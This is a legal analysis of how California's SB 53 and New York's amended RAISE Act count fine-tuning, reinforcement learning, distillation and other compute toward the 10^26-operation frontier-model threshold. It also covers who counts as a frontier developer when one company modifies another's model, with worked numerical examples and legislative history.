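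In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objected to the summary in Newsom's veto message, which described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies". He wrote that it mostly required a company to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes much of the bill fairly, but it doesn't cover the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

Opponents nevertheless treated the veto as a victory for their side of the open-source debate. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng thanked the investors and researchers who had campaigned against the bill, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which he credited with connecting with politicians. The opponents' lobbying may have influenced Newsom, but the reasons he gave would have applied equally to a bill that made everyone who modified a model responsible for their own copy.

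## How SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward 10^26 operations

SB 53 counts a model's original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward a single threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it has no lower threshold for fine-tuning. A company that does all of a model's training only has to add up the operations in its own records. If one company modifies another's model, it is much less certain which operations count, because the act defines the regulated model and the regulated company separately and doesn't clearly count the same operations for both.

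### What goes into the total

In AGORA's copy of the act, the clause right after the definition of a frontier model covers what counts toward the total. The total "shall include" the computing for "the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

"Shall include" is mandatory, so a company can't stop counting when pre-training ends. The total may also cover computing that the clause doesn't mention, because a list introduced by "include" isn't necessarily complete.

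SB 53 names reinforcement learning explicitly, so the legislature avoided the question SB 1047 had left open of whether reinforcement learning was a kind of fine-tuning. The clause sets no minimum size or cost, so even a brief run adds to the total. A company might argue that a trivial run isn't "material", a word the act doesn't define, but leaving it out would almost never change whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations. Giving a model a web browser or new instructions takes no training, so it adds nothing to the total even if it makes the model much more capable.

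The "preceding foundation model" in SB 53 can be of any size. SB 1047 did not make clear whether the original training counted if the base model was below the threshold. SB 53 clearly adds the operations used in the original training to those used in later training, at least for deciding whether the modified model is a frontier model.

SB 53 counts only modifications that "the developer applies," so modifications by others don't add to the original developer's total. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and someone else trains a copy with another 10^25. The company's own model stays below the threshold because the company didn't apply that modification.

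A frontier model must also be a foundation model, which the law defines in part as "designed for generality of output". Someone who retrains a frontier model to do nothing but design proteins could argue that the result no longer fits this definition, regardless of its total operations. The argument would be weak if the model had gained a skill in biology but could still write, translate and program, and stronger if it had lost most of its other abilities. This part of the definition would exclude some of the smaller, specialized models that Newsom's veto message had warned about.

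### When one company does all the training

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.

8 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

The model crosses the threshold just over halfway through the reinforcement learning. Without the counting clause, the company could have argued that the model was "trained" in the 8 × 10^25 run and only adjusted afterward. Any developer could then have stayed under the threshold by keeping its pre-training below 10^26 operations and putting the rest of its computing into reinforcement learning.

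The company may have duties before it reaches the threshold, because the definition of a frontier developer includes a person who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing. If the company planned both runs from the beginning, it was a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training. If it originally planned to stop at 8 × 10^25 operations, it became one when it decided to add the reinforcement learning. Before then, it could have released the 8 × 10^25 version without releasing a frontier model.

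Operations used to update the same model also add to its total. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, then updates it with another 1.5 × 10^25 in the spring and 10^25 in the autumn, the autumn version has a total of 1.05 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, although each of the three runs was below the threshold. The count restarts from zero only if the company trains a new model from random weights.

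Different versions of a model probably have separate totals, because the act applies to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Suppose the company makes a coding version and a science version of the 8 × 10^25 model, each with 1.5 × 10^25 operations of further training. The base model and both versions took 1.1 × 10^26 operations altogether, but each version took only 9.5 × 10^25, including the base model's training. The science training didn't contribute to the coding version, so it probably doesn't count toward that version's total.

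### Whether a modifier inherits the base model's computing

SB 53's duties apply to frontier developers, so anyone who modifies a model needs to know whether they are one. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" at least as much computing power to train it as "would meet the technical specifications" for a frontier model.

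Under what could be called the own-computing reading, the modifier itself has to use more than 10^26 operations, because the statute refers to what "the person has used". If a company fine-tunes another company's model with 10^24 operations, it would be odd to say that it also used the 3 × 10^26 operations that the other company performed two years earlier.

On the inherited-computing reading, the original run counts toward the modifier's total. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the counting clause. That clause includes the original training run without specifying who performed it, and the words "the developer applies" apply only to the later modifications. The clause also refers to "a" preceding foundation model, not to the developer's own. If the legislature had wanted to count only the modifier's operations, it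 could have repeated "more than 10^26 operations" instead of referring to the whole definition.

The own-computing reading is better, mainly because the other one makes part of the definition nearly redundant. If inherited computing counted, anyone who had finished training a frontier model would automatically have "used" enough, and the legislature could have stopped after "trained". Courts try to avoid readings that make a statute's words redundant. A supporter of the inherited-computing reading could answer that the extra words are needed for unfinished models, because they let the state consider what a developer intends to use, but that explains only why the definition includes "intends to use", not why it includes "has used".

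The reference back to the specifications still has a purpose on the own-computing reading. It makes clear that a company has to add its own reinforcement learning to its own pre-training, as in the 1.2 × 10^26 example. It also means that if the legislature changes the threshold for frontier models, the threshold for frontier developers will change with it.

The inherited-computing reading would also be hard to comply with. A modifier would need to know how much computing went into the base model, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to disclose that. If the base model took around 10^26 operations, the modifier might have to guess the amount. The basic report that a frontier developer publishes with a new model covers things like its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training computing. For a few weeks in June 2024, SB 1047 included a duty to provide information because its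 percentage rule depended on the same kind of number.

The act's findings also support exempting small companies that modify models, though less clearly than the definition does. They describe a need to warn the public about "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but a small company that modifies a frontier model isn't obviously behind the frontier.

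Law firms' summaries don't settle the question. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and Mayer Brown (2025) gives a similarly short description. Taken literally, these descriptions would include anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model, because they omit the requirement about the person's own computing. Wilson Sonsini refers to developers that train frontier models using more than 10^26 operations, which seems closer to the reading that counts only the person's own computing. But a one-sentence summary for clients is weak evidence of what a firm would advise a company that had modified someone else's model.

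The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, is perhaps the nearest thing to an official view. It describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and has "access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". A company with only enough compute for a small fine-tuning run doesn't have that access, so the description favors the own-computing reading. The match isn't exact, since a company might have access to 10^26 operations and use only 10^24. The committee also mistakenly described 10^26 elsewhere as a number of operations per second, when it is a total.

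The bill contained little about those who modify models. In a letter that the committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that other companies "routinely" adapt and fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk. They asked the legislature to make clear that a frontier developer's obligations did not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties", and to recognize the role of the companies that do the modifying. The legislature passed the bill without further amendments, although a sentence specifying whose computing counted toward the threshold would have answered part of the groups' complaint.

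### Two modified models under each reading

Suppose an outsider takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with another 2 × 10^25. Suppose another outsider uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 3 × 10^26.

| | 2 × 10^25 added to 9 × 10^25 | 10^24 added to 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified model's total | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.01 × 10^26 |
| Is the original developer a frontier developer? | No | Yes |
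| Is the modifier one, counting only its own computing? | No | No |
| Is the modifier one, counting inherited computing? | Yes | Yes |

The smaller base model shows the weakness of the own-computing reading. The original developer used 9 × 10^25 operations and the modifier used 2 × 10^25, so the modified model passes 10^26 and is a frontier model under the counting clause. But neither developer used enough computing on its own, so this model doesn't make either of them a frontier developer. As a result, nobody has to publish a report on the model or tell the state about a serious incident involving it. A single company that did all the same training would have both duties.

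This gap can be fairly large. Two companies that each use exactly 10^26 operations can produce a model trained with a total of 2 × 10^26 without either exceeding the threshold. Three companies can reach 3 × 10^26. In practice, this requires one company to give away a very expensive model and the next to be willing to spend tens of millions of dollars improving it.

Companies might also create the gap deliberately. The act adds up the revenue of affiliated companies to decide who is a *large* frontier developer, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates. A parent company could have one subsidiary train the base model and another do the reinforcement learning, then argue that neither had used enough computing to qualify. The state could reply that the parent was the person that had used the computing, which seems right if the parent paid for and directed both runs.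 SB 1047 would have made the state's argument easier because it treated a group acting together as one person, but SB 53's definitions contain nothing similar.

Under the inherited-computing reading, the modifier of the larger base model becomes a frontier developer despite adding only a third of one percent to the base's computing, which costs about $1 million if $1 buys 10^18 operations. Someone who fine-tunes the model for 67 cents also becomes one, because the counting clause has no minimum. Everyone who adapts a published frontier model would then have to publish a report before sharing the result. The duties of a small frontier developer are light, but it's hard to believe that the legislature wanted to impose them on thousands of hobbyists without mentioning it.

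If only a developer's own computing counts, the original developer of the larger model remains a frontier developer because of its own training, and the modifier has no duties unless it becomes a frontier developer by using more than 10^26 operations of its own. That threshold is over three times the 3 × 10^25 operations that SB 1047 required. How SB 53 counts computing matters less to the largest AI companies when they modify each other's models, since a company that has trained a frontier model of its own is already a frontier developer.

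The counting clause may leave out some training when several outsiders modify a model in turn. Suppose the original run took 9 × 10^25 operations, one modifier added 0.8 × 10^25, and the next added 0.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.03 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold. But if "the developer" means the last modifier, the clause expressly includes only the original run and that modifier's own work, which total 9.5 × 10^25 and fall below it. A court could still count all the training, because the clause doesn't exclude other computing. The drafters don't seem to have considered long chains of modifiers, which are common among people who share open-weight models.

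### How the clause changed in 2025

The counting clause entered the bill no later than mid-July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes the clause in its proposed amendments to Wiener's version of 8 July. That version may already have contained the clause, since the committee's text corrects an outdated cross-reference inside it, which suggests that the committee was editing existing words. LegiScan records the next amended version on 17 July.

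At that stage, the bill regulated "large developers" rather than "frontier developers". A large developer was a person who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $100 million. The counting clause was part of that definition and lacked the words "the developer applies", so the person's quantity of computing included the original run and any later modifications "to a preceding foundation model". This made the inherited-computing reading much easier to defend. A company with enough revenue could arguably have become a large developer by briefly fine-tuning someone else's model.

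An Assembly floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) still refers to "large developers" in summarizing the 2 September version of the bill. The 5 September amendments, the last before the bill passed, therefore probably introduced the two tiers of frontier developers and large frontier developers. By then the drafters had moved the counting clause into the definition of a frontier model and had defined a frontier developer by what "the person has used, or intends to use". The final clause counted later modifications only if "the developer applies" them.

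These changes support the own-computing reading. The drafters began with one definition that mixed up the model's computing and the person's, then separated the two and added words about the person. They probably meant to change what the definition covered. But the committee's list of recent changes mentions only "narrowing and refining various definitions", so the purpose has to be inferred from the wording. Wiener's statement in the July analysis suggests which companies he had in mind. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that they were "spending hundreds of millions of dollars".

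The expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto may have influenced the clause, but there is little evidence that it did. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report on 17 June 2025, about a month before the committee hearing. The group was led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the researchers Ng had thanked for campaigning against SB 1047.

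The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the report as concluding that training-computing thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter" to find companies that deserve closer scrutiny. The report also advised policymakers to watch for "rapid changes in how compute is allocated" between developing models and running them. The committee cited the report's doubts about computing thresholds as the reason for adding a revenue test, and its call for flexible rules as the reason for letting the state update the definitions. It didn't connect the report's advice to the counting clause, though that advice might well have led a drafter to count reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

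The revenue test also fit poorly with the report. The business groups pointed out in September that the report had called general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable", since a small company like China's DeepSeek could build a powerful model. The legislature seems to have taken the report's criticism of computing thresholds more seriously than its criticism of revenue thresholds. The final version raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but used it only to decide who had the heavier duties, so a small company that trained a frontier model was still a frontier developer.

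### Computing that the clause doesn't mention

The codified definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, do not mention synthetic data, discarded runs, merged models or the computing a model uses to produce answers. Whether each of these counts can determine if a model close to the threshold is a frontier model.

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so a model with 500 billion active parameters would use 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 operations to write 10 trillion tokens. If a developer then uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train a new model on this text, the training alone falls just short of 10^26, but including the writing brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and makes the new model a frontier model.

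The developer has the better argument here, because preparing text is a separate step from training on it, and nobody would count the effort that human authors put into the rest of the training data. The state could answer that the company performed these operations specifically to train this model, and that "shall include" doesn't limit the total to the computing listed. Either way, the computing used to train the model that wrote the text shouldn't count, because the new model isn't a modified version of it. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a frontier model's ability to a student model that SB 53 doesn't cover.

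Discarded work is common in large training runs. Suppose a company reaches 9 × 10^25 operations, finds a problem in the last part, and returns to a copy saved at 7 × 10^25, which it trains with another 2.5 × 10^25. The finished model's weights result from 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but the company has performed 1.15 × 10^26. The words "trained using" fit the smaller number better, since the discarded operations did not affect the final weights. The company's engineers may have learned something from those operations, but they also learn from small experiments, which the clause doesn't mention either.

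Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and takes almost no computing. If the company in the earlier example averages its coding and science versions, there are at least three ways to count:

- 9.5 × 10^25, if the merged model is one version with a tiny modification
- 1.1 × 10^26, if the total includes the shared base once and both sets of further training
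- 1.9 × 10^26, if the company adds the two versions' totals and counts the base twice

The middle figure makes the most sense because it counts every operation that shaped the merged weights exactly once. Under that count, a company can also turn two unregulated models into a frontier model in a few minutes by merging them. If outsiders made the two versions and someone else merged them, the merged model would again have no frontier developer under the own-computing reading.

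Running a finished model for its users isn't training, so its operations don't count toward the threshold, even if the model performs far more of them to reason through a hard problem. This shift toward using more computing after training is one reason a training threshold is a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

It is less clear whether the operations used to write a model's attempts during reinforcement learning count toward the threshold. Suppose the company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning kept only one attempt in four. Writing the attempts would have taken about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and adjusting the weights about 1.7 × 10^25. If the company counts only the adjustments, its total falls from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.7 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

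The act's wording should defeat that argument, because the total includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, and the method requires generating attempts. To be safe, a company should count every attempt, including those it discards.

Fine-tuning services also make it unclear who has used the computing. The customer supplies the data and pays for the run, but the company that owns the model performs it on its own computers, so both could be said to have trained the result. This rarely matters on the own-computing reading, because the customer is unlikely to pay for 10^26 operations and the company is usually over the threshold already. On the inherited-computing reading, every customer might be a frontier developer.

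### The yearly review of the definitions

The legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, as well as the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

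The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt the department's recommendations. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not to add poorer developers or those well behind the frontier, which would have required a new law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. SB 53's definitions are likely to change more slowly than SB 1047's computing thresholds would have, because a state agency could have changed those thresholds without returning to the legislature.

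Three of the factors the department has to consider bear directly on modifiers: definitions should be simple, usable before training starts, and verifiable by outsiders. A definition that counts only the modifier's own operations is simple and easy to apply in advance, because a modifier can plan its own run and read its own records. A definition that counts the base model's operations is neither simple nor easy to apply in advance unless the original developer publishes its total.

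Outsiders can't easily verify either approach. They can often estimate a published model's pre-training compute, but usually can't see how much reinforcement learning a company did or how many attempts it discarded. The review could lead to a disclosure rule like SB 1047's short-lived information duty, which would help both modifiers and outsiders.

The legislature could settle the main dispute with one sentence stating whether a modifier must count computing that someone else performed. The case of the 9 × 10^25 base is harder, because simply adopting the inherited-computing reading would close the gap but also regulate people who spend a few cents on fine-tuning. The legislature could avoid this by counting inherited computing only for modifiers whose own run exceeded some minimum. With a minimum of 10^25 operations, for instance, the outsider who added 2 × 10^25 would be a frontier developer,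 and the one who added 10^24 would not. This would bring back a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which SB 53 lacks.

Federal law could also affect the answer, because the department has to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. According to Wilson Sonsini, Newsom wrote when he signed the act that if Congress or the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, "subsequent action will be necessary" to align the two. New York has since adopted California's counting clause, so any ambiguity California leaves in place now affects both states.

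## New York's distillation clause and its removal in 2026

New York's legislators tried to regulate distilled models directly, which neither California bill did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version both houses passed that June, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition resembled SB 1047's and covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The second covered models distilled from such a model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

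The act defined "knowledge distillation" as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce the answers in its training data, so training the smaller model on the larger model's answers fits the definition. If the smaller model generates its own answers and the larger one only scores them, the technique is reinforcement learning, and the smaller model's developer could have argued that the clause didn't apply.

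The student also had to be smaller than the teacher, but the act didn't specify whether size meant all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. It had to be about as capable as the teacher too, but the act gave no test for deciding that. A student that matched its teacher in mathematics but was much worse at everything else would have been hard to classify. The clause covered only one generation of distillation. The teacher had to meet the 10^26 definition itself, so a third model trained on the student's answers was not a frontier model.

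### A $6 million student

Suppose the teacher is the 556-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, whose training just passes both 10^26 operations and, at $1 per 10^18 operations, $100 million. A second company uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of text and trains a 100-billion-parameter student on them.

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

That costs $6 million and uses 6 percent of the computing power set as the threshold. SB 53 doesn't cover the student, however capable it is. Under New York's clause, the student was a frontier model if its abilities came close to its teacher's.

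The teacher uses about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to generate the text, nearly twice as many as training the student takes. Their cost didn't count toward the $5 million, and neither did the cost of abandoned runs, because the act defined a model's "compute cost" as the cost of its "final training run".

The meaning of "final training run" is unclear when training has several stages. Engineers usually mean the whole run that produced the finished model, not the experiments before it. A developer might have argued that it meant only the last stage, which can be very cheap for distillation. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. If each interaction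 produced 1,000 tokens (a guess), training the 100-billion-parameter student once on the resulting 16 billion tokens would cost a little under $10,000. If a developer had already spent $8 million training that student on ordinary text, the clause would have applied only if that $8 million counted too.

Falling compute prices would have weakened the clause. At 80 cents per 10^18 operations, the $6 million student would cost $4.8 million and would no longer be a frontier model. Its teacher could lose coverage too, since 10^26 operations would cost $80 million, and the clause did not cover models distilled from an uncovered teacher.

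The student model's developer also needed to know whether the teacher model had passed both thresholds. Companies that keep their weights private often don't publish the figures needed to check this, and the act didn't require them to give those figures to users of their models.

### The $100 million condition

The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which limited the distillation clause far more than the $5 million minimum did. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The company with the $6 million student had made a frontier model but had spent only 6 percent of the $100 million, so it had no duties under the act.

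Some readers missed this, including the AI Alliance, which claimed on a campaign page against the bill that the act would bind anyone who spent more than $5 million on a distilled model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's alert, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, likewise listed spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria for being a large developer.

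The $5 million figure was originally part of the developer test. Under the New York State Senate's version of 27 March 2025, a company was a large developer if it had trained a frontier model that cost more than $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total. The definition of a distilled frontier model had no minimum cost, so a large AI company would have needed a safety protocol for every distilled model it released, even one that cost $500. By June, legislators had moved the $5 million threshold from the developer test to the definition of a distilled model, which exempted the cheaper distilled models.

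Cooley says the law Hochul signed included the older developer test, yearly outside audits and protections for employees. Those provisions were in the March 2025 bill but not in the version that passed, so the 2026 amendments had no audit requirement to remove.

The clause therefore applied mainly to companies that had already trained a very large model and then distilled it themselves. If the developer of the 556-billion-parameter teacher made its own $6 million student, it had to write a safety protocol for the student, implement appropriate safeguards, and withhold the student if releasing it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could also become a large developer by acquiring full intellectual property rights in a frontier model from a seller that kept none, but not normally by downloading published weights under a license.

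The teacher's developer also had a duty concerning students made by other people. Its protocol had to describe tests of whether people could use the model to create "another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. SB 1047's similar duty left out small, cheap students because they weren't covered models. In New York, a $6 million student was a frontier model, so the teacher's developer had to consider it in advance even if the student's own developer had no duties.

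The AI Alliance complained that an open-source developer would have to assess and mitigate all potential risks of any smaller model distilled from its own, and called this "clearly an impossibility". This exaggerated the duty, which covered only catastrophic harm and distilled models that cost more than $5 million. But a developer that publishes weights can't know who will distill them or what else will go into the distilled model's training, so it would have had to guess at the risks.

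### Fine-tuning under the June version

The June version did not mention fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have counted as distillation only if the model was trained on a larger model's answers. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on clinical notes would not have been distilling, because no larger model was involved. Fine-tuning a frontier model on its own answers would not have counted either, because the result is the same size as the original.

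It was uncertain whether fine-tuning counted toward the 10^26 operations. The words "trained using" could include it, but the cost test again depended on the meaning of "final training run". A company might use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, at $1 per 10^18 operations. The model is covered if the final run includes both stages, which cost $120 million, but not if it includes only the reinforcement learning, which costs $40 million. DWT's alert noted that California's threshold "includes fine tuning" and said nothing similar about New York's, but it advised clients to check their fine-tuning investments against New York's thresholds.

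Someone who modified another company's frontier model would almost never have been a large developer, because qualifying as one required spending $100 million on their own computing. The original developer's protocol had to cover the risk that others would modify its model. Encode, an advocacy group that defended the bill, said the bill had no provisions about responsibility for "derivative models", which was true of its definitions.

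The act also limited the original developer's responsibility for what other people did. If a person used the model to do harm, the harm counted only if three conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities
- better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it

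SB 1047's test of material enabling was easier for the state to meet than New York's test. If a stranger spent $500 removing a model's safeguards and then attacked a power grid, the company could have argued in New York that the attack was a possible but not a probable consequence of publishing the weights. CCIA (2025), a technology trade group, objected that the New York bill would hold open-weight developers responsible for "unforeseeable uses". That objection fits the March version better, since that version did not require the harm to be foreseeable.

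### The amendments of March 2026

The amending act repealed and replaced the RAISE Act's main text (New York State Senate, 2026). The Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendments moved the date to 1 January 2027, but she signed them eight days after the original date. New York's distillation clause therefore seems to have been formally in force for those eight days.

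| | Bill of March 2025 | Version passed in June 2025 | Amended act of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Foundation model over 10^26 operations |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | Covered only if it passes 10^26 operations itself |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counted toward 10^26 operations |
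| Size test for the developer | Over $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million on all of them | Over $100 million on all frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties |

With the distillation clause removed, the $6 million student model no longer counts as a frontier model, even if a large AI company distills it from its own flagship. New York's counting clause is almost the same as California's apart from its numbering, so it is equally unclear whose computing counts when one company modifies another's model.

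Lawyers advising on the amended act emphasize different things. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to assess whether doing so brings them under the law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to check whether their own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which is closer to counting only the modifier's computing. It also states that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, but that doesn't settle whether someone who changes the weights is one.

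Removing the cost test extended the law to some cheaper models. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $75 million, which was too little for the June version to cover it, but the amended act does. The new revenue test spares some developers the heavier duties. A startup with little revenue that spends $300 million of its investors' money on a frontier model was a large developer under the June version, but is now a frontier developer with lighter duties.

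### Why the clause disappeared

Nobody in the negotiations seems to have explained on the record why New York dropped distillation. Hochul's approval memo, which BillTrack50 lists as number 76 of 19 December 2025, objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). That criticism could apply to a definition that depended on "similar or equivalent capabilities". But the changes listed in the passages quoted there and by DWT concern safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, not distillation.

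How the amendments came about probably explains more. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, reported in December 2025 that Hochul had proposed to replace the entire bill with SB 53's text, with minimal changes. Two anonymous sources who had seen her edits described them, and her spokesperson declined to discuss the details. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she didn't get the replacement. Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, then negotiated a compromise that kept several of New York's provisions, but not the distillation clause. SB 53 had no similar clause, so New York's would have disappeared with the rest of the old text unless someone fought to keep it.

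Industry had objected to the clause, usually as part of a broader complaint. The AI Alliance (2025) warned the legislature's leaders in a letter of 10 June 2025 that developers might restrict open-source releases because of obligations that applied merely "because they build AI derived from frontier models". It also called the number of training operations a "bad proxy for actual risk", since small, efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. The distillation clause was the only part of the definition that addressed this problem, and the amended act relies even more heavily on the number of operations.

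Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology trade group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". But Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so it may have wanted less alignment.

The sources also told Lapowsky that the clause was meant to keep companies like DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models by distillation, under New York's rules. One of them complained that Hochul's office had "just let China off the hook". But the clause would have done less than that suggests, because DeepSeek would have had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, and distillation is attractive mainly because it costs much less. To cover a company with one or two cheap distilled models, the legislators would also have had to change the large-developer test.

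### What New York added to California's definitions

The amended act defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", as SB 1047 did but SB 53 does not. This makes it harder for a parent company to stay under the threshold by splitting a model's training between subsidiaries. If one subsidiary trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another, acting in concert with it, adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, New York can treat them as one person that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

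New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and it also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. The June version did not limit the academic exemption to institutions in the state. The exemption has little effect if only a modifier's own computing counts, because few university laboratories can afford 10^26 operations. It matters a great deal if modifiers inherit the base model's total, because a university laboratory that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a published frontier model would then be exempt in New York but could be a frontier developer in California.

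The university exemption is weak evidence that legislators expected the base model's computing to count toward a modifier's total. The exemption would be almost pointless otherwise, but it was already in the March 2025 bill, before New York had a counting clause. It also protects the university and not the model, so a company that takes over a laboratory's modified model and trains it further has to work out its own legal position.

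The AI Alliance criticized the June exemption, arguing that a model built at a university could be as dangerous as any other. It also said that corporate laboratories doing similar research got no exemption and might stop working with academics in New York.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the cybersecurity of banks and insurers, will administer the act. The office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The act sets no deadline for using these powers. DWT notes that California's law gives its agency no comparably broad power.

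The office could clarify by rule whether a modifier must count the base model's operations, although a court might disagree with its reading. It could also consider making frontier developers publish their training totals, which modifiers would need if they had to count those operations. It probably couldn't restore the distillation clause, because the 10^26 threshold is in the statute and a student model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations is far below it.

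Hochul wrote in her memo that when an unaffiliated third party had modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amended act doesn't include that sentence, but the office could adopt the idea.

A May 2026 bill by Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, would expand the office's role by requiring it to set minimum standards for large frontier developers' safety frameworks by 1 July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill leaves the definition of a frontier model unchanged, so those standards would also not apply to a company whose only model was a distilled model that was cheap to train.

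## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require when a model is modified

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The amended RAISE Act contains the same requirement, according to the law firm Cooley. If someone else modifies the model, the original developer doesn't have to publish anything about the modified version and may never have to report the harm that version causes.

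### When an update needs a new report

The report must appear no later than the release. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Companies can include all of this in a system card, the technical document they usually publish with a new model.

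SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" or tie it to the number of operations. Suppose a company has a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to train it on hacking tasks. That adds a third of one percent to the total, but it could make the model far more dangerous, and such a change should count as substantial. Training the same model on poetry with ten times as many additional operations might not count as substantial.

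The phrase "substantially modified" triggers the requirement to publish both basic facts about the model and risk summaries. An update that adds six languages makes the published list of languages out of date, even if the risk of catastrophe hasn't changed. A company that considers only risk would see no need for a new report.

An update that stays inside the company doesn't trigger a report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. Sharing the model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment either. A large frontier developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

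The reporting duty covers a modified version of "an existing frontier model", which need not be the developer's own. A frontier developer that retrains another developer's open-weight frontier model and releases the result must publish a report if the modification is substantial. Anyone who is not a frontier developer has no such duty, however dangerous their modified version is.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A startup that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish a report, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't. The attorney general would have to rely on another law, perhaps the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general.

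### What the companies count as substantial

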